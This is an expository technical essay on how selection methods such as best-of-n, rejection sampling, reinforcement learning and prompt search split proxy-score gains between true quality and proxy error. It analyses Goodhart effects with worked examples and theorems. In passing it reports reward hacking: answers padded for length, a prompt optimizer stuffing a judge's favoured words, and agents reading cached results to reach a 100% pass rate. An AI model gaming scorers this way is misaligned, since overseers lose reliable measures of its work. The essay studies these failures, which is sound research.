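# How selection methods divide pressure between true quality and proxy error

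## Proxy scores, selection and the idea of optimization as conditioning

Developers improve language models largely by scoring their outputs. A program or a second model gives each output a number, and some procedure then makes high-scoring outputs more common by discarding the low-scoring ones, retraining the model toward the high-scoring ones, or making variations on the best. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether an answer is right or helps the person who asked, so researchers call it a proxy. What can go wrong is usually called Goodhart's law, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

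In the severe form, called overoptimization, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. Overoptimization improves the proxy score on new examples too, but quality falls because the proxy measures it imperfectly.

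A score can therefore rise because the outputs are better, because the proxy overrates them more, or both. The mixture clearly depends on the proxy. It is much less obvious whether it also depends on the selection method, so that two methods reaching the same score with the same proxy would produce outputs of different quality.

### A scorer that overrates long answers

A bias towards length is the best-documented flaw of this kind. A reward model is a neural network that learns to score individual answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Raters tend to favour longer answers, and the model learns this tendency too. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, if one answer scores one point higher than another, a rater should prefer it about 73% of the time.

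Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a language model against such a reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm). On questions from the WebGPT dataset, the average answer grew from 100 tokens, or word pieces, to 230. To measure how much of the score gain came from something other than length, they sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, but 53% remained on technical questions from StackExchange, where the original answers already ran close to the length limit.

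Picking among samples has a milder version of the same effect. Singhal and colleagues also drew eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, which averaged 141 tokens. No scorer choosing among the same eight answers could exceed that average, but training produced much longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used the same length-biased reward model to choose the best of eight answers and to label answer pairs for direct preference optimization, a training method. Correcting the reward model's length bias made answers less verbose in both cases.

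Mutation can also exploit a scorer's errors. In prompt optimization, a program rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the rewrites that score better, so if the scorer overrates length, adding an instruction to elaborate is enough to raise the score. The measured case involves vocabulary instead of length. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer whose mutated prompt wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge model's preferred words. A companion paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), reports that the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change.

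Reward models still show length bias, but its direction has become less predictable. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on short and padded versions of correct answers and found a significant length effect in all five. An older model preferred the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalized length, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

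### True quality, proxy score and proxy error

Let V be the true quality of an output, U its proxy score, and X the proxy error, defined as U minus V. Then

U = V + X

holds for every output by definition. A padded answer worth 0.1 that scores 1.0 has an error of +0.9; a terse, correct answer worth 0.9 that scores 0.8 has an error of −0.1. The subtraction only makes sense if both quantities share a scale, which raw reward-model scores do not supply, since adding a constant to all of them changes no comparison. A constant error is harmless for the same reason. If X is the same everywhere, U and V rank all outputs identically, and choosing by one is choosing by the other. Damage requires errors that differ between outputs.

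The additive form is common; *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation with different letters. Reading X as a list of bad features can be misleading, because a feature such as length may contribute to both V and X. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness. That part belongs to V. The equation also does not imply that X is random noise or independent of V; both are strong additional assumptions.

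The base model, π0, is the probability distribution over a model's possible outputs for a prompt before any selection or training on the proxy. A selection operator is any procedure that turns π0 into a new distribution π with higher proxy scores. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, small enough to compute by hand. The error column is the difference between the two columns before it.

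| Output | Base probability π0 | Proxy score U | True quality V | Proxy error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 | +0.52 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 | +0.90 |

Outputs d and e are exploits, with high scores and low quality, and the base model rarely produces them. The base model's average score is 0.30 and its average quality is 0.31. Keeping only outputs that score at least 0.80 raises the average score to 0.83 and average quality to 0.79, so nearly all of the gain in score reflects better quality. Raising the threshold to 0.92 increases the average score to 0.93 but lowers average quality to 0.36. At a threshold of 1.00, only e remains, and quality is 0.10, which is lower than with no selection.

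KL divergence measures how far such an operator has moved the distribution. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)) over outputs drawn from π, measured in nats. OpenAI notes that when an operator keeps only the outputs in some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's base probability. The three bars above keep 20%, 4% and 0.5% of the base model's outputs, so their divergences are 1.6, 3.2 and 5.3 nats.

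KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing either the proxy or the true score. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, one of them overrated. A shift of 0.28 nats away from the overrated output reduces the average error, while a shift of only 0.013 nats toward it increases the error.

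### Five ways to raise a score

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the base model one at a time, accepts or rejects each based on its score, and returns an accepted one. The simplest rule is to accept any output that clears a fixed bar, as in the example above. Some papers also use the name for best-of-n, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score, without applying a bar. Neither procedure changes the model, and both require extra samples for every answer.

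Policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. The model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then produces the next batch. PPO and GRPO both work this way, and GRPO compares each output's score with those of others sampled for the same prompt. Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model to keep the trained model from drifting too far.

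Direct preference optimization (DPO) also changes the model's parameters, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. It uses a fixed set of answer pairs, each with the preferred answer marked, and trains the model to favour that answer more than the base model does. The proxy score is implicit in the preferences.

Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, keeps some of the best, and alters or combines them to produce new ones. Candidates can be prompts rather than answers. In one experiment in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), they were prompts for a summarizing model, and each prompt's score depended on how closely the resulting summaries matched reference texts. The search ran for 30 generations with a population of at most ten.

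### When a method acts as conditioning

A selection operator acts as conditioning if, for each prompt, there is a function w such that every output y satisfies

π(y) = π0(y) · w(U(y)).

Score-only reweighting multiplies each output's base probability by a factor, w, that depends only on the output's proxy score. Conditioning on the score exceeding a threshold is the special case where w is zero below the threshold and constant above it. The definition also covers rules where w increases gradually with the score. In every case, two outputs with equal scores keep the same relative odds they had in the base model.

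What follows for quality depends on one further object. The quality curve m(u) is the average true quality of base-model outputs whose proxy score is u. Group the outputs by score. Within a group w is constant, so it comes outside the sum, and the rest of the group's contribution is its base probability times its average quality:

E_π[V] = Σ_y π0(y) · w(U(y)) · V(y) = Σ_u π0(U = u) · w(u) · m(u)

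π(U = u) = π0(U = u) · w(u), and therefore E_π[V] = Σ_u π(U = u) · m(u).

The selection method changes how often each score u occurs, but not the average quality m(u) at that score. Average quality after selection is therefore the average of m(u) over the new distribution of scores, and average error is the average of u − m(u) over the same distribution. Together, the curve m(u) and the new distribution determine how the gain is divided between quality and error.

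In Wahi's example each score belongs to one output, so the quality curve is the V column, which rises to 0.9 at a score of 0.80 and then drops sharply. Best-of-n and the fixed bar both average quality over this curve and differ only in how they weight the scores. Best-of-n on these five outputs reaches its highest average quality, about 0.68, at n = 8, and falls toward 0.10 as n grows. The fixed bar reaches 0.79 because it excludes every output scoring below 0.80, while best-of-8 still returns b fairly often.

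*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an equivalent result: the change in the average of any bounded property of the outputs equals the covariance, under the base model, between that property and the weight. The proof covers best-of-n and the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the algebra is the same for any w. When the property is V, the result implies that average quality rises exactly when better outputs tend to have larger weights. The paper applies the formula to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, which grows if agreeable answers are over-represented among high-scoring ones. If the proxy has no error, then m(u) = u, and every w that increases with the score improves quality.

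A method can fail the test without changing the scores. Suppose two answers both score 0.80 and are equally likely under the base model, but one is sound, with a true quality of 0.9, and the other is padded, with a true quality of 0.3. The quality curve at 0.80 is then 0.6, and reweighting by score alone cannot change that. Training might, if the network learns padding more easily than soundness. If the odds shifted from even to nine to one in favour of padding, quality at that score would fall to 0.36 while the proxy score stayed at 0.80. Training could also shift the odds towards the sound answer, in which case it would do better than conditioning.

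The theorems in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* about proxy errors with light and heavy tails assume that optimization is like conditioning and that V and X are independent. The post acknowledges that real optimization "is not simply conditioning", since gradient-based training favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to the score. In the discussion, one commenter's null hypothesis was that training does about as well as conditioning, because nobody has engineered those tendencies to favour V over X. Another commenter objected to privileging that hypothesis. Both positions are guesses about whether m(u) still holds after training, which experiments can check by comparing true quality at matched proxy scores.

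### Which Goodhart effects selection alone can produce

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent, with its own goals, exploits the choice of metric.

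Pure reweighting can produce both the regressional and extremal effects. The quality curve rises more slowly than the score in the regressional effect and turns down at high scores in the extremal effect, as in the five-output example. This downturn is what makes overoptimization possible under conditioning.

Reweighting cannot produce the causal effect, because it alters no output. Suppose, as Gao and colleagues do for illustration, that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Picking the longer of two existing answers then yields, on average, a somewhat more informative one, whereas a model that learns to add words makes its answers longer without making them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore classify a mistaken causal belief, when one only selects, as a worse case of the regressional or extremal effect.

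The adversarial effect requires an agent that acts on its knowledge of the metric, but a fixed base model does not respond to the weights placed on its outputs. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies. More recent agents have at least found stored answers. In the evaluations Wahi describes, agents with file access could read cached results from earlier runs, and the pass rate was 100% with the exploit, compared with 68.1% in clean runs. If a base model already produces behaviour like that, reweighting will amplify it, and the quality curve will be low at the highest proxy scores before selection begins.

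## How conditioning on a proxy score splits between quality and error

For any method that only reweights outputs by score, average quality depends on the quality curve m(u). The shape of that curve depends on how V and X vary together across the base model's outputs. The easiest case to solve is when V and X are normally distributed and independent, so an output's quality doesn't help predict its error.

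### The Gaussian split

Let k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Independence implies that Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X) and that the covariance of V with U is just Var(V). The quantity V − kU then has zero covariance with U:

Cov(V − kU, U) = Var(V) − k·Var(U) = 0.

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so V − kU has the same average at every score. Rearranging gives the quality curve, which is a straight line:

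m(u) = E[V] + k·(u − E[U]).

This is equation 1 of Gao and colleagues, who also show that it holds approximately when V is normal and the error is confined to a narrow range. Averaging the line over whatever distribution of scores a selection method produces gives

E_π[V] − E[V] = k·(E_π[U] − E[U]).

A fraction k of any gain in average score is therefore true quality, and the remaining 1 − k is error. Because the curve is straight, average quality depends only on the new average score, so a hard threshold and a gentle reweighting that reach the same average score give the same average quality.

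In the standard example, V and X both have mean 0 and variance 1, so k = 1/2 and a gain of 4 in U consists of 2 in V and 2 in X. One way to get that gain is to keep only outputs that score at least 3.54, about 0.6% of the total. Picking the best 0.6% by V directly would have given an average quality of 2.83, so the noise in the proxy removes roughly 30% of the possible improvement. Among outputs that score exactly 4, about 95% have a true quality between 0.6 and 3.4. With a noisier proxy whose error variance is 3, the same gain of 4 in U includes only 1 in V.

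The even split comes from how quickly normal probabilities fall. In the standard example, the joint density of quality v and error x is proportional to e^(−(v² + x²)/2). This gives e⁻⁴ for a score of 4 made of 2 and 2, and e⁻⁸ for one made of 4 and 0, so the even split is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. Each further unit of either quantity reduces the density by a larger factor than the last, so high scores usually come from a moderate amount of both.

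### Why this model cannot explain a fall in quality

The slope k is positive whenever quality varies. Any reweighting that raises the average score therefore also raises average quality, however strong the selection, although the proxy is inefficient.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, as measured by a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The best-of-n result is more informative here because best-of-n only reweights the base model's outputs, so training can't explain the drop. They concluded that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or some other Goodhart effect was involved, and they thought the extremal effect was mainly responsible.

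Dropping normality alone is not enough to make m(u) fall. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the error is independent of V and has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upward, then m(u) never decreases, whatever the distribution of V. If an independent error's density is not log-concave, m(u) falls somewhere for at least one two-valued distribution of V. The paper also shows that for normal errors, the slope of m(u) at each score equals the remaining variance of V at that score divided by the variance of the error. In the standard example this is 0.5/1, which matches k.

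Under pure reweighting, quality can fall only if the error depends on V, or is independent of V but not log-concave.

### Heavy-tailed errors return quality to its starting point

An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which fall by a smaller factor with each further unit. If quality and error are independent and both have this density, a total of 4 has joint density proportional to exp(−2.83) when each contributes 2, but exp(−2) when one contributes all 4. High scores therefore come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and if error has the heavier tail, they come from error.

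To see the effect on average quality, suppose V is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average before selection is 1, and we keep only outputs with U ≥ t. The table gives the average quality of the kept outputs for three kinds of independent error. The first follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1. The second is a Laplace error, whose tail decays exactly exponentially, and the third is normal with variance 1.

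| Threshold t | Power-law error | Laplace error (scale 1) | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

To pass a threshold of 100, a bad output needs an error of at least 100 and a good one needs at least 98. Under the power law, an error of at least 98 is only 6% more likely than one of at least 100, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. Under the normal distribution, passing a threshold of 10 is decisive evidence of quality, because an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 10.

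Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. Their first four theorems concern KL penalties in reinforcement learning, while Theorems 5 and 6 concern plain conditioning on the score. Theorem 5 makes four assumptions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x approaches twice the chance that a single one does, so a large total nearly always comes from one large term. Lognormal and power-law distributions qualify.
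- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then the average quality of the selected items, E[V | U ≥ t], approaches the overall average, E[V], as the threshold t grows, even though their scores increase without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t. Values below −h are too rare to affect the average. Between −h and h, the chance that the error is large enough to bring the score up to t is nearly the same for every value of V, so conditioning leaves V's distribution there almost unchanged. Between h and t − h, both quality and error would have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one very large error. Above t − h, quality alone would nearly account for the score, but this is too rare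 because quality has a lighter tail than error. As t grows, only the range from −h to h contributes, so the average of V approaches its average without conditioning.

If error is independent of quality, conditioning on a score threshold cannot lower average quality below the base average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise, and its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the answer. If the error is fixed at some value x, the condition U ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and keeping only the larger values of V cannot lower its average. Since this holds for every x, it holds on average. It also holds for any weight that increases with the score, because such a weight is a mixture of thresholds. In Wahi's five-output example, quality fell from a base average of 0.31 to 0.10, so the error there could not have been independent of quality.

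Kwa and colleagues checked the theory by simulating best-of-n selection, drawing up to 65,536 samples from distributions in which quality varied twice as much as error. As the number of samples grew, quality kept rising when errors were normal, but rose and then declined when errors came from a lognormal distribution or a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. The decline began at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of the six combinations they tried, and much later in the sixth. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, quality never rose much above its starting point.

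Theorem 5 describes a limit, which may be far beyond any realistic amount of selection. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality clearly declined within 512 samples when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with up to six degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is thinner but still a power law, quality was still rising at 512 samples, even though in theory it must eventually come back down.

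### Very light errors let quality grow without limit

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. The last condition means that errors above t + 1 eventually become far rarer than errors above t. Normal errors satisfy it, but errors with exponential tails don't, because their ratio approaches a positive constant. Under these assumptions, E[V | U > t] grows without limit, whatever the shape of V's tail.

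For any quality level c, outputs below c need at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold than outputs above c + 1. At high thresholds, that extra unit is so improbable that almost none of the selected outputs are below c. This holds for every c, so average quality eventually exceeds any given level as the threshold rises.

If the standard example had an error variance of 9 instead of 1, quality would still grow without limit, but it would make up only a tenth of any gain in score. Real quality presumably has a ceiling, and Gui and colleagues analyze that case. With independent normal errors, average quality approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the base average and the maximum, as in the middle column of the table, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the base average.

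Kwa and colleagues' two theorems therefore make the shape of the error's tail decisive, but only if the error is independent of quality.

### When the error depends on quality

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives one reason to doubt that error is independent of quality. More ambitious research plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. Kwa and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that a weaker assumption, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, is not enough.

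Let true quality V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the proxy's error X be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every V, and it is exact for the best and worst outputs.

If the error variance were 4 everywhere, the Gaussian formula would give m(u) = u/5, which grows without bound. Making the proxy perfect for exceptional outputs removes that growth. An exceptional output can score 10 only if its quality is 10, which has a density proportional to e^(−50). An ordinary output with V = 0 needs an error of 10 to get the same score, and that error has a density proportional to e^(−12.5). Nearly every output with a very high score is therefore an ordinary one with a large positive error, so average quality cannot exceed 1 in the limit.

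Kwa and colleagues state that the limit is 0, but this appears to be a slip. For outputs with V between −1 and 1, the density at score u is proportional to

exp(−v²/2 − (u − v)²/8),

which, as a function of v, is proportional to exp(uv/4 − 5v²/8). As u increases, the term uv/4 dominates and the distribution of V piles up at the top edge of the range, so the limit is 1. The approach to it is slow and far from steady:

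| Score u | 1.7 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality m(u) | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 1 |

The counterexample still holds, because quality stays bounded, whereas under Theorem 6 it would grow without limit. Quality also drops by two-thirds between scores of 1.7 and 4. About 2% of outputs score 4 or more, so the drop is not confined to extremely rare scores.

Gui and colleagues prove that if quality is bounded and the error is normal with a variance that depends on V, then average quality at extreme scores tends to the value of V at which the error variance is largest. This is because, at high scores, a difference in error variance changes the log-probability in proportion to the square of the score, while a difference in quality changes it only in proportion to the score. In the counterexample, the variance is the same for every V, so selection still favors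 higher V. A small change, making the variance peak at V = 0, would give the limit of 0 that Kwa and colleagues intended. If the variance peaked at a value below the base average, strong selection would give lower average quality than no selection.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a more familiar setting. It covers problems whose answers are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores are more spread out.

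Take V = 1 for correct answers and V = 0 for wrong ones, and suppose half of all answers are correct. Let correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The error again averages zero in both groups. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score u is correct are

m(u) / (1 − m(u)) = 2·exp(−(u − 1)²/2 + u²/8).

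The quality curve rises from 0.55 at a score of 0 to a peak of 0.70 at 1.33. It then falls to 0.45 at a score of 3, 0.14 at 4 and 0.015 at 5. Selecting only answers that score about 4 or more would be much worse than picking at random, even though the proxy is unbiased and both groups have light-tailed errors.

Yano and colleagues also estimate how many samples it takes for the best wrong answer to catch up with the best correct one. If the mean scores are μ_c and μ_w and the standard deviations are σ_c and σ_w, the number is roughly

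exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means are 3 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the crossover comes at about 90 samples. Such a reward model would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one 91% of the time, so a test on pairs of answers would give little warning of the problem. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.5 moves the crossover to about 66 million samples, where the problem hardly matters in practice.

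When error depends on quality, conditioning on ever higher scores can drive average quality to minus infinity, even if the proxy is unbiased. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an example in which very bad outputs receive enormous errors that are positive or negative with equal probability. The errors cancel on average, but the highest scores belong overwhelmingly to terrible outputs with a positive error.

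### What the tails of real reward models look like

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

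Random sampling rarely finds extreme values, so the paper also used a method designed for adversarial attacks on language models to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary output, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A model that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model could have gained much more at a much smaller KL divergence.

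These results are evidence against Theorem 5's scenario in ordinary reward models, but the evidence is not very strong, for two reasons. First, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Second, and more fundamentally, the measurements describe the proxy score U, while the theorem is about the error X on a scale where U = V + X. A threshold rule depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs, but tail shape also depends on the scale. For example, replacing every score by its exponential leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a normal distribution into a heavy-tailed lognormal one. Whether a reward model's raw scores look normal is therefore informative only if the raw scale is also the right one for measuring quality.

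Two later papers study heavy tails, but neither finds them in practice in the sense of Theorem 5. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a wide range from light to heavy. But they first rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and by "heavy" they mean that many responses score near the maximum, not that the error can take arbitrarily large values. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their theory on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed and on token-level attacks.

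Gui and colleagues measured the top of the quality curve directly. They used public data covering 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, each marked right or wrong. For each of the 65 reward model and task combinations, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of responses with that of all responses. In 59 combinations, the top eighth was at least as accurate as the average. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

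Starling-7B was one of the six exceptions. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave an accuracy 16.5 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues had found that the scores of a Starling 7B model were close to normal on chat text. The two findings are compatible because wrong answers can dominate the top scores without a heavy tail, as in the example with two normal distributions. Gui and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the upper scores alone could predict where limiting the number of samples would help, but these predictions were worse than chance. Accurate prediction required labels showing which high-scoring answers were correct.

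A second experiment shows how sensitive the top of the curve can be to the reward model's input. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and scored the same answers in several formats with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. When the input included both question and answer, the top-scoring 1% of answers were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than average. When it included only the answer, they were 3.1 points less accurate than average. Hiding the question but keeping the usual conversation format left them 4.9 points above average, so missing information does not fully explain the drop.

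Kwa and colleagues had already suspected that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explained the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. They allowed for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested. The programming results favour dependence, at least for code, since the failures there appear within 32 samples, without extreme scores. A downturn is also far from universal in these results. For most of the reward models and tasks, the curve was still above the base average in the top eighth, though 32 samples per prompt are too few to show what happens at higher scores.

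## Rejection sampling and best-of-n

Accepting any output whose score meets a fixed threshold and returning the highest-scoring of n outputs are both exact score-only reweightings, and their weights have simple formulas. Papers use the name "rejection sampling" for both, and also for retraining a model on the outputs that pass such a filter. Retraining is a score-only reweighting only if the new model exactly reproduces the distribution of those outputs.

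### The weight each score receives

Suppose a fraction p of the base model's outputs pass the score threshold. Sampling until one passes and returning it multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/p and reduces every other probability to zero. This takes 1/p draws on average. A softer version accepts each output with a probability that rises with its score, so each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to its acceptance probability.

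For best-of-n, let F(u) be the share of base-model outputs that score u or less. The highest of n independent draws is at most u only if all n are, which has probability F(u)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winning score, n·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ times the base density, so the weight is

w(u) = n·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹.

In best-of-n, any of the n draws can win, and the other n − 1 must score lower. With n = 10, an output at the top of the ranking becomes 10 times as likely as in a single draw, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and the median output about one-fiftieth as likely. Only outputs in roughly the top 23% become more likely.

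The formula assumes that scores vary continuously. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the version for a finite set of outputs with distinct scores. The probability of returning y is F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ, where F₋(y) is the share of outputs scoring strictly less than y. If several draws tie for the top score and one is picked at random, tied outputs keep the relative odds they had in the base model, so best-of-n still passes the test for conditioning. Tournament selection in evolutionary search applies the same rule to a population of candidates.

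### How far best-of-n moves the model

It helps to replace each score by its percentile, q = F(U), which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. After best-of-n its density is n·qⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that weight:

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln q] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln q averages −1/n under the new distribution. Ten draws give 1.40 nats, 100 give 3.62 and 1,000 give 5.91. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization. A bar that keeps the top 1/n of outputs has a divergence of ln n, almost one nat more than best-of-n when n is large.

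Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and the proxy prefers 1. Best-of-n can at most make the model always produce 1, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The gap comes from repeated draws, since a second copy of the same output adds nothing to the choice. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws coincide. That probability is usually tiny for long answers, so the formula is nearly exact, but the formula may be far off for short ones. Tied scores also create a gap. For example, with a pass/fail grader and a base pass rate of 20%, the divergence never exceeds −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats, however many samples are drawn.

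### Only ranks count, and no output gains more than a factor of n

The weight depends only on the score's percentile. As with a threshold, rescaling the scores without changing their order makes no difference, so the tail of the raw scores has no separate effect. If M(q) is the average quality of base-model outputs at score percentile q, then the average quality after selection is the integral of M(q)·n·qⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.

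OpenAI estimates best-of-n results for many values of n from one batch of N samples. The sample with the i-th lowest proxy score in the batch has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n samples with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. Averaging the samples' true quality with these probabilities as weights covers every possible subset, so there is no need to run best-of-n repeatedly.

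Ranks also limit what more samples can achieve. Beirami and colleagues show that the highest-scoring of n samples outscores a fresh draw from the base model with probability at most n/(n + 1), a bound that reaches 90% at n = 9. Beyond that, extra samples mostly shift probability within the top tenth of the ranking, where a pairwise accuracy test has few examples.

Because F(u) cannot exceed 1, the weight cannot exceed n. This limit also follows from the fact that best-of-n can only return an output it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given output in n attempts is at most n times its base probability. The same limit applies to whole classes of outputs and to any rule for choosing among n draws. If the base model exhibits some behaviour once in a million outputs, best-of-100 exhibits it at most once in 10,000. A threshold that keeps the top 1/n of outputs has the same limit, but it raises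 the probability of every output it keeps by the full factor of n.

### A rare exploit

Suppose one in 1,000 base-model outputs is an exploit that has a true quality of −5 but a higher proxy score than any other output. The true quality of the rest follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores them correctly. On random pairs of outputs, this proxy would pick the better one about 99.8% of the time.

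Best-of-n returns the exploit if it appears at least once among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the best of n normal draws, whose average quality we can call eₙ. Therefore

E[V] = 0.999ⁿ·eₙ − 5·(1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| n | KL (nats) | Chance of returning the exploit | Average quality if no exploit appears | Average quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | −0.005 |
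| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 4.9% | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63.2% | 3.24 | −1.97 |

Quality peaks near n = 50 and falls below the base model's between n = 400 and n = 500. Each tenfold increase in n improves the best ordinary output less than the one before, while the exploit's share initially grows almost in proportion to n. At n = 10, that share is close to its cap of 10/1,000. The proxy score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern with a gold reward model.

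The share of exploits rises more abruptly with a score threshold than with best-of-n. If the threshold keeps the top 1% of outputs, exactly a tenth of those are exploits. If it keeps the top 0.1%, all of them are, while best-of-1,000 still returns an ordinary output more than a third of the time.

The cap also shows when best-of-n is safe. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, best-of-1,000 would return it 0.1% of the time, and average quality would be about 3.23. Best-of-n rarely finds flaws much rarer than 1/n, but a method that searches harder could still find them.

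### What a scorer's average error guarantees

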